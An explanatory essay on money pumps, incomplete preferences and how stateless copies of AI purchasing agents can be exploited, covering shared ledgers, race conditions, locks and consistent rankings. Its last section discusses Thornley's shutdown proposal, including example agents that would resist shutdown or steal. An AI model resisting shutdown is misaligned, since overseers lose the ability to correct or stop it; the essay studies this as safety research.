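Philosophers use money pumps, in which one agent makes all the trades, to argue that certain preferences are irrational. If a hundred copies make one trade each, it isn't obvious that anyone has been irrational. The answer depends partly on whether a money pump has to extend over time, which philosophers dispute for cyclic preferences.

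In a 2013 article, Gustafsson argued that a series of trades only illustrates a defect that cyclic preferences already have. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could face a single choice among all three, and would prefer another option to whichever one it chose. David Lewis similarly thought that sets of bets that guarantee a loss matter because they reveal contradictory opinions, not because swindlers are common.

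Levy (2014) replies in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that preferences between pairs of options need not determine a preference among all three. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He thinks staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Faced with all three, he can choose Rome and be satisfied. Levy concludes that neither a single choice among all three options nor a series of trades shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

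Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that a preference cycle can appear only across several choices, because a single choice among three options reveals just the one the agent most prefers. The argument rests on the assumption that choices reveal preferences, which Piper attributes to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who introduced the money pump in 1955. Piper adds that an agent unable to remember the past and plan accordingly "is not capable of rational choice under any description".

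If Piper is right, a single stateless copy is not a rational chooser, and only the larger system of copies, harness and account can be called irrational, since it extends over time and could keep a record. This seems too strong, because a stateless model can still make a single well-informed choice, such as refusing a contract that is worse in every respect. But Piper is right to emphasize memory, which the system lacks.

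The purchasing copies do better on Gustafsson's single-choice test. Offered A at $0, B at $10 and A at $20 together, a copy would take A at $0 or B at $10, since it prefers A at $0 to A at $20. It can always choose an option without preferring one of the others. Cyclic preferences fail this test, but gaps in preferences do not, so the factory's losses do not reveal a defect in any copy's preferences. The losses result from how the owner divided the work. Two human clerks who could each swap contracts, but were never told about the other's swaps, could lose money in the same way.

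### One agent or many

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask a related legal question, whether a hypothetical assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection is one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who can be held responsible, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals, at which the law could direct penalties and incentives.

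Under thin identity, the factory's owner is responsible for every swap, since all the copies trade on the owner's behalf. Thick identity also favours treating the copies as one agent, because they have the same preferences. But having the same preferences doesn't give them the same information, so the copies can still trade in circles even if they count as one agent.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by people, that would hold property and sign contracts in its own name. They expect badly organised ones to waste their resources and disappear, leaving those that act coherently. A company whose copies fell for the purchasing pump would be wasting money in this way. But at $10 a swap this selection would be slow, and a rich owner could keep paying for years.

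A copy's view of its own identity matters less than whether the copies share a record of their trades. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an identical deployment in an independent environment is the same self, and whether they would accept that deployment as a substitute if a maintainer shut them down. A purchasing copy could answer yes to both questions and still not know that another copy gave up A yesterday.

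### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No experiment or incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a counterparty profiting by approaching separate instances of the same agent. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because each swap looks reasonable in its own conversation log and the loss becomes visible only when someone adds up the fees.

The closest experiment is Andrews and Sarkar's study of sure-profit bets, which used separate prompts to imitate users whose conversations share no context. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions about a stock. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the contradictions, but asking about less closely related events together increased them.

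Randomness explains little of this inconsistency between sessions, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in five repetitions. Andrews and Sarkar also tried seven irrelevant remarks, including one about a phone battery being at 70%, and most of them significantly increased the possible profit. A trader might profit more by making different remarks to different instances, but the researchers did not test this. The profits are calculated, since nobody placed the bets.

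*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to trading without a record. In its simulation, an agent runs online shops for a year and negotiates with suppliers. When the agent's context reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest messages, but the agent can save up to 20 notes that are not deleted. The researchers examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. On these purchases, agents using 16 of the 18 models paid further above the best price they had already won than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The agents rarely used their notes, which accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls.

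This suggests that many agents fail to use a good price they have already obtained. One agent ran each business throughout, so the result does not involve separate copies, and the suppliers followed fixed rules that did not target lost records. Fan and colleagues also caution that their measure captures the outcome but not its cause, so the agents may have forgotten the earlier prices, or remembered them and bargained badly.

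In Project Vend, the shop experiment described earlier, customers gained from the agent's past concessions. Anthropic reports that customers talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes, and that it then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. But Anthropic describes a single agent that gave in repeatedly, not separate copies that were unaware of each other's trades.

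A direct experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the purchasing example and make 100 alternating offers in one conversation, then make the same offers in 100 separate conversations. A third version would also use separate conversations but tell the model the lowest total at which the factory had given up each contract and the fees paid so far. If the model lost much more in the second version than in the other two, the missing record would be the cause. If it lost little in all three, it would probably be settling the gap the same way each time, so the supplier would have nothing to exploit.

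## Sharing one record among copies running at the same time

A shared record protects the owner only if the copies take turns using it. If two copies check it at the same moment, each can get permission for a trade that the rule would forbid once the other copy had made its trade.

### Two permitted trades with a forbidden result

The company again has two interchangeable factories, each with its own copy of the purchasing software. The first factory has contract A and the second has contract B. This time both copies use one ledger, which applies the never-trade-back rule to the company's total holdings. The owner cannot rank one contract of each kind against two of the same kind unless the totals paid differ by at least $50. B's supplier offers the first factory a swap to B for $10, and A's supplier offers the second factory a swap to A for $10.

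| Step | Copy 1, first factory | Copy 2, second factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the ledger: one A and one B, $0 paid, nothing given up | |
| 2 | | Reads the same |
| 3 | Finds that its swap leads to two Bs at $10, which the rule allows | |
| 4 | | Finds that its swap leads to two As at $10, which the rule allows |
| 5 | Records that the company is giving up one A and one B at $0, and accepts | |
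| 6 | | Records the same, and accepts |
| 7 | Gets confirmation and writes $10 as the new total | |
| 8 | | Gets confirmation and writes $10 as the new total |

The company again has one A and one B, but it has paid $20. If copy 2 had read the ledger after copy 1 finished, it would have seen that the company had two Bs and had paid $10. It would have worked out that its swap would bring the company back to one A and one B with $20 paid, and refused. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on timing.

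The ledger now shows $10 in fees instead of $20 because each copy added its fee to the $0 it had read. Correcting the total would not fix the problem, because holding one A and one B after paying $20 is strictly worse than holding the same pair after paying nothing, so the old entry stops counting under the expiry test described earlier. Suppliers cannot trigger that test with one swap at a time, but they can with two simultaneous swaps, and they can collect another $20 by repeating them.

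Rereading the ledger just before accepting a trade shortens the time in which another copy can change it, but doesn't eliminate that time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, whereas a tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to change what it has read. Code can check the ledger much faster, but a supplier may take days to confirm a trade, so the check also has to count pending trades. It has to refuse any offer that would break the rule either if those trades went through or if they fell through.

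### Checking and writing in one step

The direct remedy is to read the ledger, check the offer and record the pending trade in one indivisible step, which databases provide as a transaction. Serializable isolation, the strictest common database setting, guarantees that the result is one the transactions could have produced by running one after another. Whichever copy went second would therefore have seen the first copy's pending trade and refused its own offer.

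A weaker setting can allow the race. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined snapshot isolation, under which each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction started. The database cancels one of two overlapping transactions only if both write to the same item. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the standard counterexample, known as write skew, in which one transaction reads x and writes y, the other reads y and writes x, and both succeed. The purchasing copies would do much the same if the ledger kept a separate row for each factory, since each copy would read both rows but change only its own.

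Amazon's database Aurora DSQL supports only snapshot isolation, and *Aurora DSQL* (2026) recommends arranging the data so that breaking a business rule forces two writes to the same item. For the purchasing ledger, it would be enough to make every trade update one shared row when the trade is recorded as pending.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the effect of checking and reserving budget in one indivisible step. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each agent's call to Claude Haiku 4.5 used 23. In the unprotected version, each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three agents passed the check and together used 69 units. When a lock made each agent check and reserve in one step, none of 30 trials went over budget. The settings removed nearly all randomness, so the trials demonstrate the mechanism but don't estimate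 how often it occurs. Khan's catalogue of budget failures in agent software includes 11 cases of the same pattern.

The protection also prevented some permitted work. Because nobody knew the exact price of a call beforehand, each agent had to reserve 31 units, so only one call went ahead although the budget could have paid for two. Similarly, the purchasing software would turn down some good offers while it waited for a supplier to reply about a pending trade.

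### Locks and queues

A lock reserves a contract for one copy and makes the others wait. The copy must hold the lock from when it first reads the ledger until it has recorded its trade. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four or eight agents read a customer's order, consult GPT-4o-mini and then change the order. Locking each database call separately left 3 conflicts per run with four agents and 7 with eight, the same as with no locks, because the agents released the lock while they were planning. Locking the whole workflow removed the conflicts, but in a simulated version it also made agents wait when they were working on different orders. Rechecking just before each change also removed the conflicts, by rejecting 3 changes per run with four agents and 7 with eight.

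Copies that use locks can also block each other. If copy 1 locks A and waits for B while copy 2 locks B and waits for A, neither can continue. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on ten pairs of office and server tasks that they had designed to conflict.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
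| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Cancel and retry after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the token cost |
| Notify the other agent and let it repair its work | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged the notice in 5% of trials |

The last method, the researchers' own, relies on undoing actions. A supplier doesn't have to refund a swap fee, so a trading harness needs to prevent the conflict. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that retrying uses few extra tokens when conflicts are rare. Token use rose about 10% when agents had to abandon 9% of their attempts, and each further retry required about one more model response.

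Taking shared items in a fixed order prevents deadlocks. *DPBench* (2026) tested agents that each needed two shared items and reached for them at the same time. With five agents and no communication, the share of runs ending in deadlock ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing the Gemini agents to take the items in a fixed order reduced their rate to zero. A harness could enforce a fixed order in code by always locking item A before item B.

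The harness should not hold a lock while a copy negotiates, because a supplier could freeze the company's trading by replying slowly. It can lock the ledger just long enough to record a pending trade, but it must not cancel that entry merely because time has passed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why with an example in which two workers may make one payment each. The first sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the software assumes the payment failed and gives the first worker's allowance to the second, who has already made one payment and now makes another. Then the first payment goes through, making three payments from an allowance of two. The harness could clear old entries safely if each acceptance had a deadline after which the supplier could no longer confirm it.

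Sending all acceptances through a single process avoids most of these problems. The copies can still negotiate in parallel, since only the final checks have to run one at a time. Even if each check took a tenth of a second, one process could handle 36,000 an hour, far more than a factory needs. But all trading stops if the process fails, and a copy may negotiate a good deal and then find that another copy's trade has ruled it out.

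### Giving each copy its own goods

An owner can also give each copy sole authority over certain goods. If only one copy may trade a factory's contract, no other copy can swap it at the same time, so that copy's own record is enough to stop anyone from using the contract in a money pump.

Dividing write authority among the copies is not enough when the rule depends on everything the company has. In the table above, each copy already traded only its own factory's contract. Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live server cluster. One agent repaired services that were running a faulty version while another made a test copy of one of them. The second agent had read the version before the repair, and the first had listed the services before the test copy existed, so the test copy still had the fault. The agents never changed the same object, and both reported success.

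Applying the rule to each factory separately would cap the loss at $20, as with the separate trade records described earlier.

Dividing resources in advance can leave them unused. In Khan's budget experiment, splitting 60 units three ways gave each agent 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could act. With 100 units, each agent got 33 and all three finished. A factory also cannot trade while its copy is down, unless the owner transfers the authority to another copy. The transfer needs care because the old copy may have sent an acceptance just before it stopped.

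### When a copy cannot reach the record

A network fault can cut a copy off from the ledger. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, describes the choice this creates. As The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* explains, no system for storing and reading data on an unreliable network can guarantee all three of these properties:

- **Consistency:** every read and write behaves as if there were a single up-to-date copy of the data.
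- **Availability:** every request eventually gets an answer.
- **Partition tolerance:** the system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses messages between its parts.

Real networks fail, and during a fault a system must choose between consistency and availability. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch treat this choice as one case of a more general conflict between guaranteeing that a system never does anything wrong and guaranteeing that it always eventually does something.

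The theorem applies to the purchasing copies because copy 2, when disconnected, cannot tell whether copy 1 has completed its swap since copy 2 last read the ledger. If copy 1 has swapped, copy 2 would break the rule by accepting the offer from A's supplier, and if copy 1 has not, copy 2 would pass up a permitted trade by refusing.

A trading agent that can't reach the shared record should usually refuse trades, because it keeps a working contract and can trade again once the connection returns. Accepting makes sense when waiting would do more harm than breaking the rule, for example if the contract expires tonight and the factory would have to stop. The owner should decide this in advance and keep the exception narrow, since a supplier who knows that disconnected copies keep trading has a reason to disconnect them.

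Zhu and Wang prove a related result about budgets. If the connection between copies breaks, those on both sides cannot keep spending from an undivided shared allowance without risking overspending. A copy that received its own share beforehand can safely keep spending it.

When the connection returns, the harness has to combine two versions of the ledger. It should add up the fees, keep every option that either side gave up, and then delete redundant entries. According to *MemTX* (2026), many memory systems for agents instead keep the most recently written version or ask a model to merge them. Keeping the latest version could overwrite the entry for A at $0, which would make the agent vulnerable to the pump again.

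### Double spending

Digital cash has a similar problem. A digital coin is data, so its owner can copy it and pay two shops with it. The coin looks valid at each shop, just as each purchasing copy's trade looks permitted on its own. The bank can prevent this double spending by checking every coin against a list of spent ones before the shop hands over the goods, but then the shop needs a connection to the bank.

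In 1988, David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed digital coins that can be spent offline. Spending a coin twice reveals the spender's identity, so the bank can punish fraud afterwards. This deters dishonest customers, but it would not help the purchasing company, because its copies trade back by accident and its suppliers keep the fees.

*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that participants don't have to agree on one order for all payments if every account has a single owner, but that if k processes can spend from the same account, those k need a way to reach agreement. Several copies trading one factory's contract are like processes sharing an account, and assigning the contract to one copy makes it like an account with a single owner.

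*CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh, 2022) describes a protocol for shared accounts that lets payments proceed in parallel if the balance covers all of them, and makes the owners agree on an order only when it might not. A trade ledger could work the same way. Suppose one copy wants to swap A for C while the other swaps B for D, and the owner has the same kind of gaps between all these combinations. The company would end up with one C and one D at $20. The rule allows the swaps in either order, so neither copy has to wait.

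### Histories that travel with the goods

The harness could also attach the record to the goods. After the first factory swaps A for B, the harness would add a note to contract B recording that the factory gave up A at $0 to get it. The harness would also add a digital signature, a code computed from the note's text and a secret key. Any copy could use the matching public key to confirm that the harness wrote the note and that nobody had altered it. A copy that later received an offer of A at $20 would read the note and refuse, without contacting a central ledger.

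This works only if the copy sees the whole history. A's supplier has no reason to show a note that would lose it a sale, so the history has to stay with what the factory holds rather than what the supplier offers. The history should also include refused offers, even though no goods changed hands.

An old history also keeps its valid signature, so a copy that reads last week's version can verify who wrote it but not whether it is the latest. Numbering the entries reveals a gap in the middle but not missing entries at the end, and two copies can still each add a different entry 12 to the same history. Zhu and Wang describe this limit for signed permissions, which can show that two workers are both entitled to act but not which of them may use the last unit of a budget. Deciding that requires a single owner or a shared check, which the travelling history was supposed to make unnecessary.

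Interchangeable goods create another loophole. If one copy sells contract B for cash and another uses the cash to buy A, the history stays with B and the cash has no record of it. A supplier can likewise exchange marked bolts for identical unmarked ones. Refusing all goods without a history would close part of this loophole but would also exclude every new supplier. Separate histories also would not reveal the loss in the two-factory example, because neither contract's history includes the other factory's trade.

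### What experiments with agents have measured

The results about transactions, partitions and shared accounts apply to any software, with or without a language model. No experiment appears to test parallel copies that share a trade record and a never-trade-back rule. Researchers have measured how often agents act on outdated or conflicting shared information. Those measurements show how the problem arises, but they don't provide a failure rate for trading.

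Khan's study of concurrency found that system design matters most. When a planner, an executor and a monitor shared an editable workspace, an agent read a value that was later overwritten with a different one in 90 of 100 sessions. This happened in none of 500 sessions across five designs without such a workspace, and in none of 600 existing records of agents at work, though few of those records involved shared editable data.

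An outdated value changes what an agent does only in some cases. In a controlled task, Khan replaced the outdated value with the current one, and the agent assigned a different priority in 150 of 200 cases. In other sessions, the correction changed all 43 decisions by agents reviewing a document, 18 of 33 by agents resolving a support ticket, and none of 100 by agents writing a definition. A trade check is most like the document review, because the right answer depends on what the record contains.

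Automatic checks can prevent such errors. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had agents plan data systems using shared documents. Without checks, 590 of 639 updates were based on outdated information. When software compared the versions an agent had read with the current ones before accepting an update, none of the 638 updates were. But the software could track only 26.1% of the information agents used in a single step, because agents also relied on what they had read earlier. A ledger check avoids this gap if the harness looks up the entries itself.

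Showing an agent the new value is more reliable than telling it that something has changed. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) changed files just after agents had read them, then asked the agents about the current contents.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
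| Software updated or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agents in Lyu and colleagues' experiment handled notices better, probably in part because each notice included the new value. For the purchasing software, "the company now has two Bs and has paid $10" would be a stronger warning than "the ledger has changed".

Combining a check with the action that depends on it is harder when agents use many different tools. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks in which outside data could change between an agent's check and its next action. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the data and fusing tools reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The check and the action are easier to combine in a trading harness, because every purchase can go through one function that checks the ledger first.

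Conflicts can also go unnoticed when different agents hold the two halves of the evidence. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, hid contradictory claims in legal documents and compared a single agent with a lead agent that had to delegate the reading to workers. With delegation, the system found both claims in 68.7% of cases, up from 50.2%, but recognised the conflict in only 13.2%, down from 16.2%. The researchers see the workers' reports to the lead as a main target for improvement. In a purchasing team, one copy may know that the company gave up A at $0 while another is considering A at $20, and the second copy needs that exact entry before it answers the supplier.

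## Choice rules that need no record

Copies can do without a shared ledger if they settle preferential gaps in a way that cannot produce a cycle of trades. They can refuse every swap across a gap or all follow the same full ranking of the options. Either way, a copy needs to know only what the factory holds and what the supplier is offering. But refusing swaps means missing some gains, and a full ranking removes gaps that the owner may have reasons to keep.

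### Trading only for an improvement

Under the strict-improvement rule, an agent accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option to the one it holds. *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of an agent with no preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza. The agent keeps whichever one it has when offered the other.

Wentworth compares such an agent to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. In the purchasing example, one member could value A's speed at $50 more than B's durability, and another the reverse, while both want lower fees. The committee would approve a swap from A to B only if it left the factory at least $50 better off in cash. A copy that holds A at $0 therefore refuses B at $10, so the first trade of the money pump never happens.

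If strict preference is transitive, an agent that follows this rule also obeys the never-trade-back rule without a record. It trades only for something it prefers, so it never holds anything worse than what it gave up. It also never holds anything worse than an offer it refused. Suppose it refused Y while holding X and now holds Z, which is either X or something better. If it preferred Y to Z, it would also have preferred Y to X and would have accepted Y. The current contract is therefore all a copy needs to know about the past, even if a different copy made each earlier trade.

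A money pump can work without charging for swaps between options the agent doesn't rank. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe one in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that exploits an agent willing to take any option that is not worse than the one it has. The agent swaps A for B for free, pays ten cents to upgrade B to a better version, B+, and then swaps B+ for A for free. It has A again and ten cents less. A harness that only blocked fees on unranked swaps would not stop this pump, because the agent pays only for an upgrade it prefers. The strict-improvement rule stops it, because neither free swap is an improvement.

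### When the route to a better contract crosses a gap

Gustafsson calls an option a sweetening of A if it is just like A but certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. In the single-sweetening case, an agent that has A can trade it for B and then trade B for A+, a sweetening of A, but it cannot rank B against A or A+. If it trades only for improvements, it refuses B and never gets A+.

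Suppose A's supplier gives a $40 discount to customers who switch from a competitor. The factory could swap A for B for $10, then swap back for another $10 and collect the discount. It would then have A at −$20, which is better than A at $0. A copy following the strict-improvement rule refuses B at $10 and keeps A at $0. It would do the same if the discount were $500.

An agent with memory could do better. The never-trade-back rule permits both swaps. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that knew about the discount would reject staying with A because it prefers the plan that ends with A at −$20.

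Foresight helps a stateless copy less. Even if one copy took B to get the discount, the next copy would have B at $10 and an offer of A at −$20. These differ by only $30, so it cannot rank them, and under the strict-improvement rule it stays with B. The harness could solve this by passing on the plan or requesting that the suppliers put both swaps into one binding contract. The combined trade replaces A at $0 with A at −$20, which any copy would accept.

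### One ranking for every copy

The owner can instead give every copy the same completion, a full ranking that keeps all the owner's preferences and fills the gaps. *Why Subagents?* describes a way to build one, starting with an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If the arrows form no cycle, the options can be placed in a line with every arrow pointing forward, and each option's place in the line is its score. Several such lines are usually possible, because the preferences don't determine the order of unranked options.

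The purchasing software can choose contracts by score. The owner assigns each kind of contract a dollar value, and the harness subtracts the total fees to get the score. The owner keeps all the values less than $50 apart, so the software still picks the cheaper contract whenever total fees differ by $50 or more. If A's value is $0 and B's is $20, B at $10 scores 10 and A at $0 scores 0, so a copy swaps A for B. A at $20 scores −20, which is below B's 10, so every later copy refuses to swap back.

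No series of trades can pump copies that follow such a ranking. Each copy accepts a trade only if the score rises, so the factory's final contract scores at least as high as everything it held or refused earlier. The ranking gives a higher score to any option the owner prefers, so the owner can't prefer any of those earlier options to the final contract. The proof uses no information about the past and doesn't depend on which copy made which trade.

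A shared ranking also makes the discount easier to get. With the values above, the score rises from 0 (A at $0) to 10 (B at $10) to 20 (A at −$20), so the copies accept both swaps. If A and B had equal values, a copy would have to look ahead and accept a temporary fall in the score. But it could predict that the next copy would complete the route, since both use the same ranking.

Bales and colleagues doubt that finite agents can have complete preferences, because ranking infinitely many outcomes consistently might take more computation than any such agent can do. A formula largely avoids this problem, since the harness calculates scores only for the offers it receives. Like the ledger, though, the formula has to cover every term that a supplier could make worse.

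A ranking also doesn't prevent every conflict between simultaneous trades. Suppose the company has two A contracts and would gain $30 from having one A and one B instead. Two copies could each swap A for B at the same moment, leaving the company with two Bs and $20 in fees. When the value of one factory's contract depends on the other's, the copies still need to take turns.

### Random rankings and random answers

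An owner with no reason to favour A or B might leave the choice to chance. Suppose the owner tosses one coin for each pair of contract kinds and gives all the copies the results. With three kinds, the results might be B over A, C over B, and A over C. The copies would then swap from A to B to C and back to A, paying $30 each time round.

For n kinds of contract, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of results, and only n! of them match a ranking. The chance of a cycle therefore rises from 25% with three kinds to 62.5% with four and 88% with five. Tossing a separate coin for each exact pair of offers would be worse, because a supplier who lost one toss could change the payment date and get another toss.

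Drawing one full ranking at random avoids these cycles. The owner can draw a value between $0 and $50 once for each kind of contract and give every copy the same values. Any draw produces a completion, so the proof above applies. Total fees also stay below $50, because every swap must raise the score and no contract's value exceeds $50. That limit holds even if A's supplier keeps reissuing A under new names to get new draws. However, if each copy drew its own values, one might favour A and another B, and the pump would work again.

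Setting the model's temperature to zero does not give the copies a ranking, or even a fixed answer for each pair. Identical prompts should then get the same answer, but a slightly different prompt can get a different one. Position bias also remains, and even without it, the most probable answers can form a cycle, as in Goldstein's example. The ranking should therefore be in the harness's code.

The table compares copies that start with A and share no record. The fees are for 100 alternating offers at $10 a swap, and the last column covers one chance to use the $40 discount.

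| How the copies settle the gap | Fees over 100 offers | Do they get A at −$20 by way of B? |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each offer | $500 on average | A quarter of the time |
| Always take the offer listed first | $1,000 | Yes |
| Accept only improvements | $0 | No |
| Share a ranking that values B $20 above A | $10 | Yes |
| Share a ranking that values A and B equally | $0 | Only if they look ahead |

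### Pressure to fill the gaps

*Why Subagents?* presented the strict-improvement rule as a stable way for agents to act when their preferences have gaps. Wentworth later changed his position and argued, with David Lorell, that such agents will tend to complete their preferences because doing so lets them do better by their own standards.

Their example is about two people choosing pizza toppings, but the argument also works for contracts. Suppose a company has 100 factories with A at $0 and 100 with B at $10. The first group can swap to B at $10, and the second can swap to A at −$20. Copies of an agent that accept only improvements refuse all these offers. If the owner instead has 50 randomly chosen factories in each group accept, the company ends up with 50 As at $0, 50 As at −$20 and 100 Bs at $10. It still has 100 As and 100 Bs, but 50 of the As cost $20 less.

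Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar gain is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. The agent can commit in advance to accept some swaps between options it cannot rank, with probabilities chosen so that the third option comes up as often as before. Such gains remain possible until no such trio is left, at which point the agent's preferences amount to a full ranking with ties.

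Thornley replies that the argument covers only agents that refuse every swap across a gap without looking ahead. An agent that knows about the discount can compare whole series of trades and choose the one that ends with A at −$20. If the agent doesn't know about the discount, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

Filling a gap also doesn't always reduce missed gains. Suppose a shortsighted agent is equally likely to face a choice where taking B leads to a better version of A and one where taking A leads to a better version of B. If it takes A with probability p in both cases, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for any p. If the first case instead has a 60% chance, always taking B lowers the chance of a miss to 40%, the lowest possible.

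Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Suppose A's supplier might offer the discount once the factory has B. If the factory keeps A, it ends with A at $0 either way, while if it takes B, it ends with A at −$20 if the offer comes and B at $10 if it doesn't.

Bales and colleagues propose a principle that would require taking B. They call an action competitive if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however things turn out. When only some actions are competitive, the principle requires choosing one of them. Taking B is competitive, but keeping A isn't, because if the discount comes, A at $0 is worse than A at −$20. They find this principle plausible but defend only a weaker one, that competitive actions are permissible.

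Thornley rejects principles of this kind because they produce cycles. Consider these four options, where each coin toss uses the same coin:

- B for certain
- a slightly worse B on heads, or a slightly better A on tails
- A for certain
- a slightly worse A on heads, or a slightly better B on tails

Each option beats the next in a pairwise comparison, and the last beats B. When all four are available at once, none is competitive, so the principle requires nothing. But stateless copies often see only two options at a time. If they applied the principle, a supplier could lead them around this cycle.

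Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents trade shortsightedly but plan ahead when committing themselves. This would be odd in a single agent, but it fits an owner who writes rules for stateless copies. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer might fill a shortsighted agent's gaps, but points out that the designer can also choose to keep them. For ordinary supply contracts, the owner has little reason to keep them.

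### Whether repeated choices fill gaps anyway

An agent that takes account of its past may act as if it had filled some gaps in its preferences. Once the purchasing software has given up A at $0, it always keeps B at $10 when offered A at $20, although it cannot rank the two. Petersen uses the word "trammelling" for cases where repeated choice reduces an agent's permissible options.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows its decision tree. A plan ending with A at $20 was never permissible, because the agent could have kept A at $0, so refusing A at $20 rules out no plan that was permissible at the start. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict what it will reach, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

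Trammelling can occur when the agent meets options it had not considered, but Petersen proves a limit on it. Suppose the options fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two options from the same class but no two from different classes. The agent then remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes, however many choices it has made before.

This guarantee doesn't cover the purchasing software, because its options don't form such classes. The software can rank A at $0 against B at $60, and B at $60 against B at $10, but it can't rank A at $0 against B at $10.

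Wentworth objects that an agent that chooses a plan at the start still completes its preferences, only earlier. Once it has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan's outcome. Someone worried about an agent's behaviour needs to know what it will do, and the fact that it could permissibly have picked another plan offers little reassurance.

Petersen replies that one choice does not reveal a full ranking. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B may pick A+ when it faces the same three options again. The permissible options also show which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging, which matters for shutdown.

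For copies of a model, the answer depends on whether each copy picks its own plan or the owner draws one ranking for all of them. When each copy picks its own, their varied choices keep the gap in the model's preferences visible, but suppliers can exploit the differences. A single ranking prevents that exploitation, but Wentworth's objection then applies in full because every copy behaves as if the gap had never existed.

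### Gaps as protection against resisting shutdown

Thornley wants agents to have gaps in their preferences for safety reasons. *The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's whole operation, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down.

Indifference would not be enough, because any small improvement to the longer trajectory would then give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

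In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) adds the condition that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour a wheel selects will not bribe the seller to rig the wheel. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or spend resources resisting it.

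| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing it yields one more paperclip for both times, so the agent allows shutdown.

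Ranking all trajectories by their number of paperclips would remove this protection. A ranking that favoured shorter trajectories would give the agent a reason to seek shutdown. Drawing a ranking at random would be especially risky, because if the ranking favoured longer trajectories, every copy would have the same reason to resist shutdown. The strict-improvement rule fits the proposal better, since an agent that follows it never gives anything up to move across a gap.

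But some complete rankings are compatible with the proposal. Thornley argues that any realistic action leaves some chance of shutdown at every possible time. Under some further conditions, an agent of the proposed kind would then have a complete ranking of its realistic options, and would choose as if it could not affect when shutdown comes. Stateless copies could share such a ranking. The purchasing software would then assign dollar values to contracts but none to how long it keeps running.

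Such a ranking has its own drawback. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can get $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it gets another $100 if it is still running later. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, but the agent steals anyway because it gets $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it, since it doesn't resist.

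Thornley also argues that money pumps need not push agents to fill the gaps in their preferences, because agents can make a plan and stick to it. A stateless copy cannot stick to an earlier copy's plan unless the harness passes the plan on. The gaps may also disappear without pressure from money pumps. If an agent came to prefer one of two options it doesn't currently rank, it would choose that option, and its current preferences don't oppose that choice. It therefore has no clear reason to protect the gap. Thornley has called this a serious limitation.

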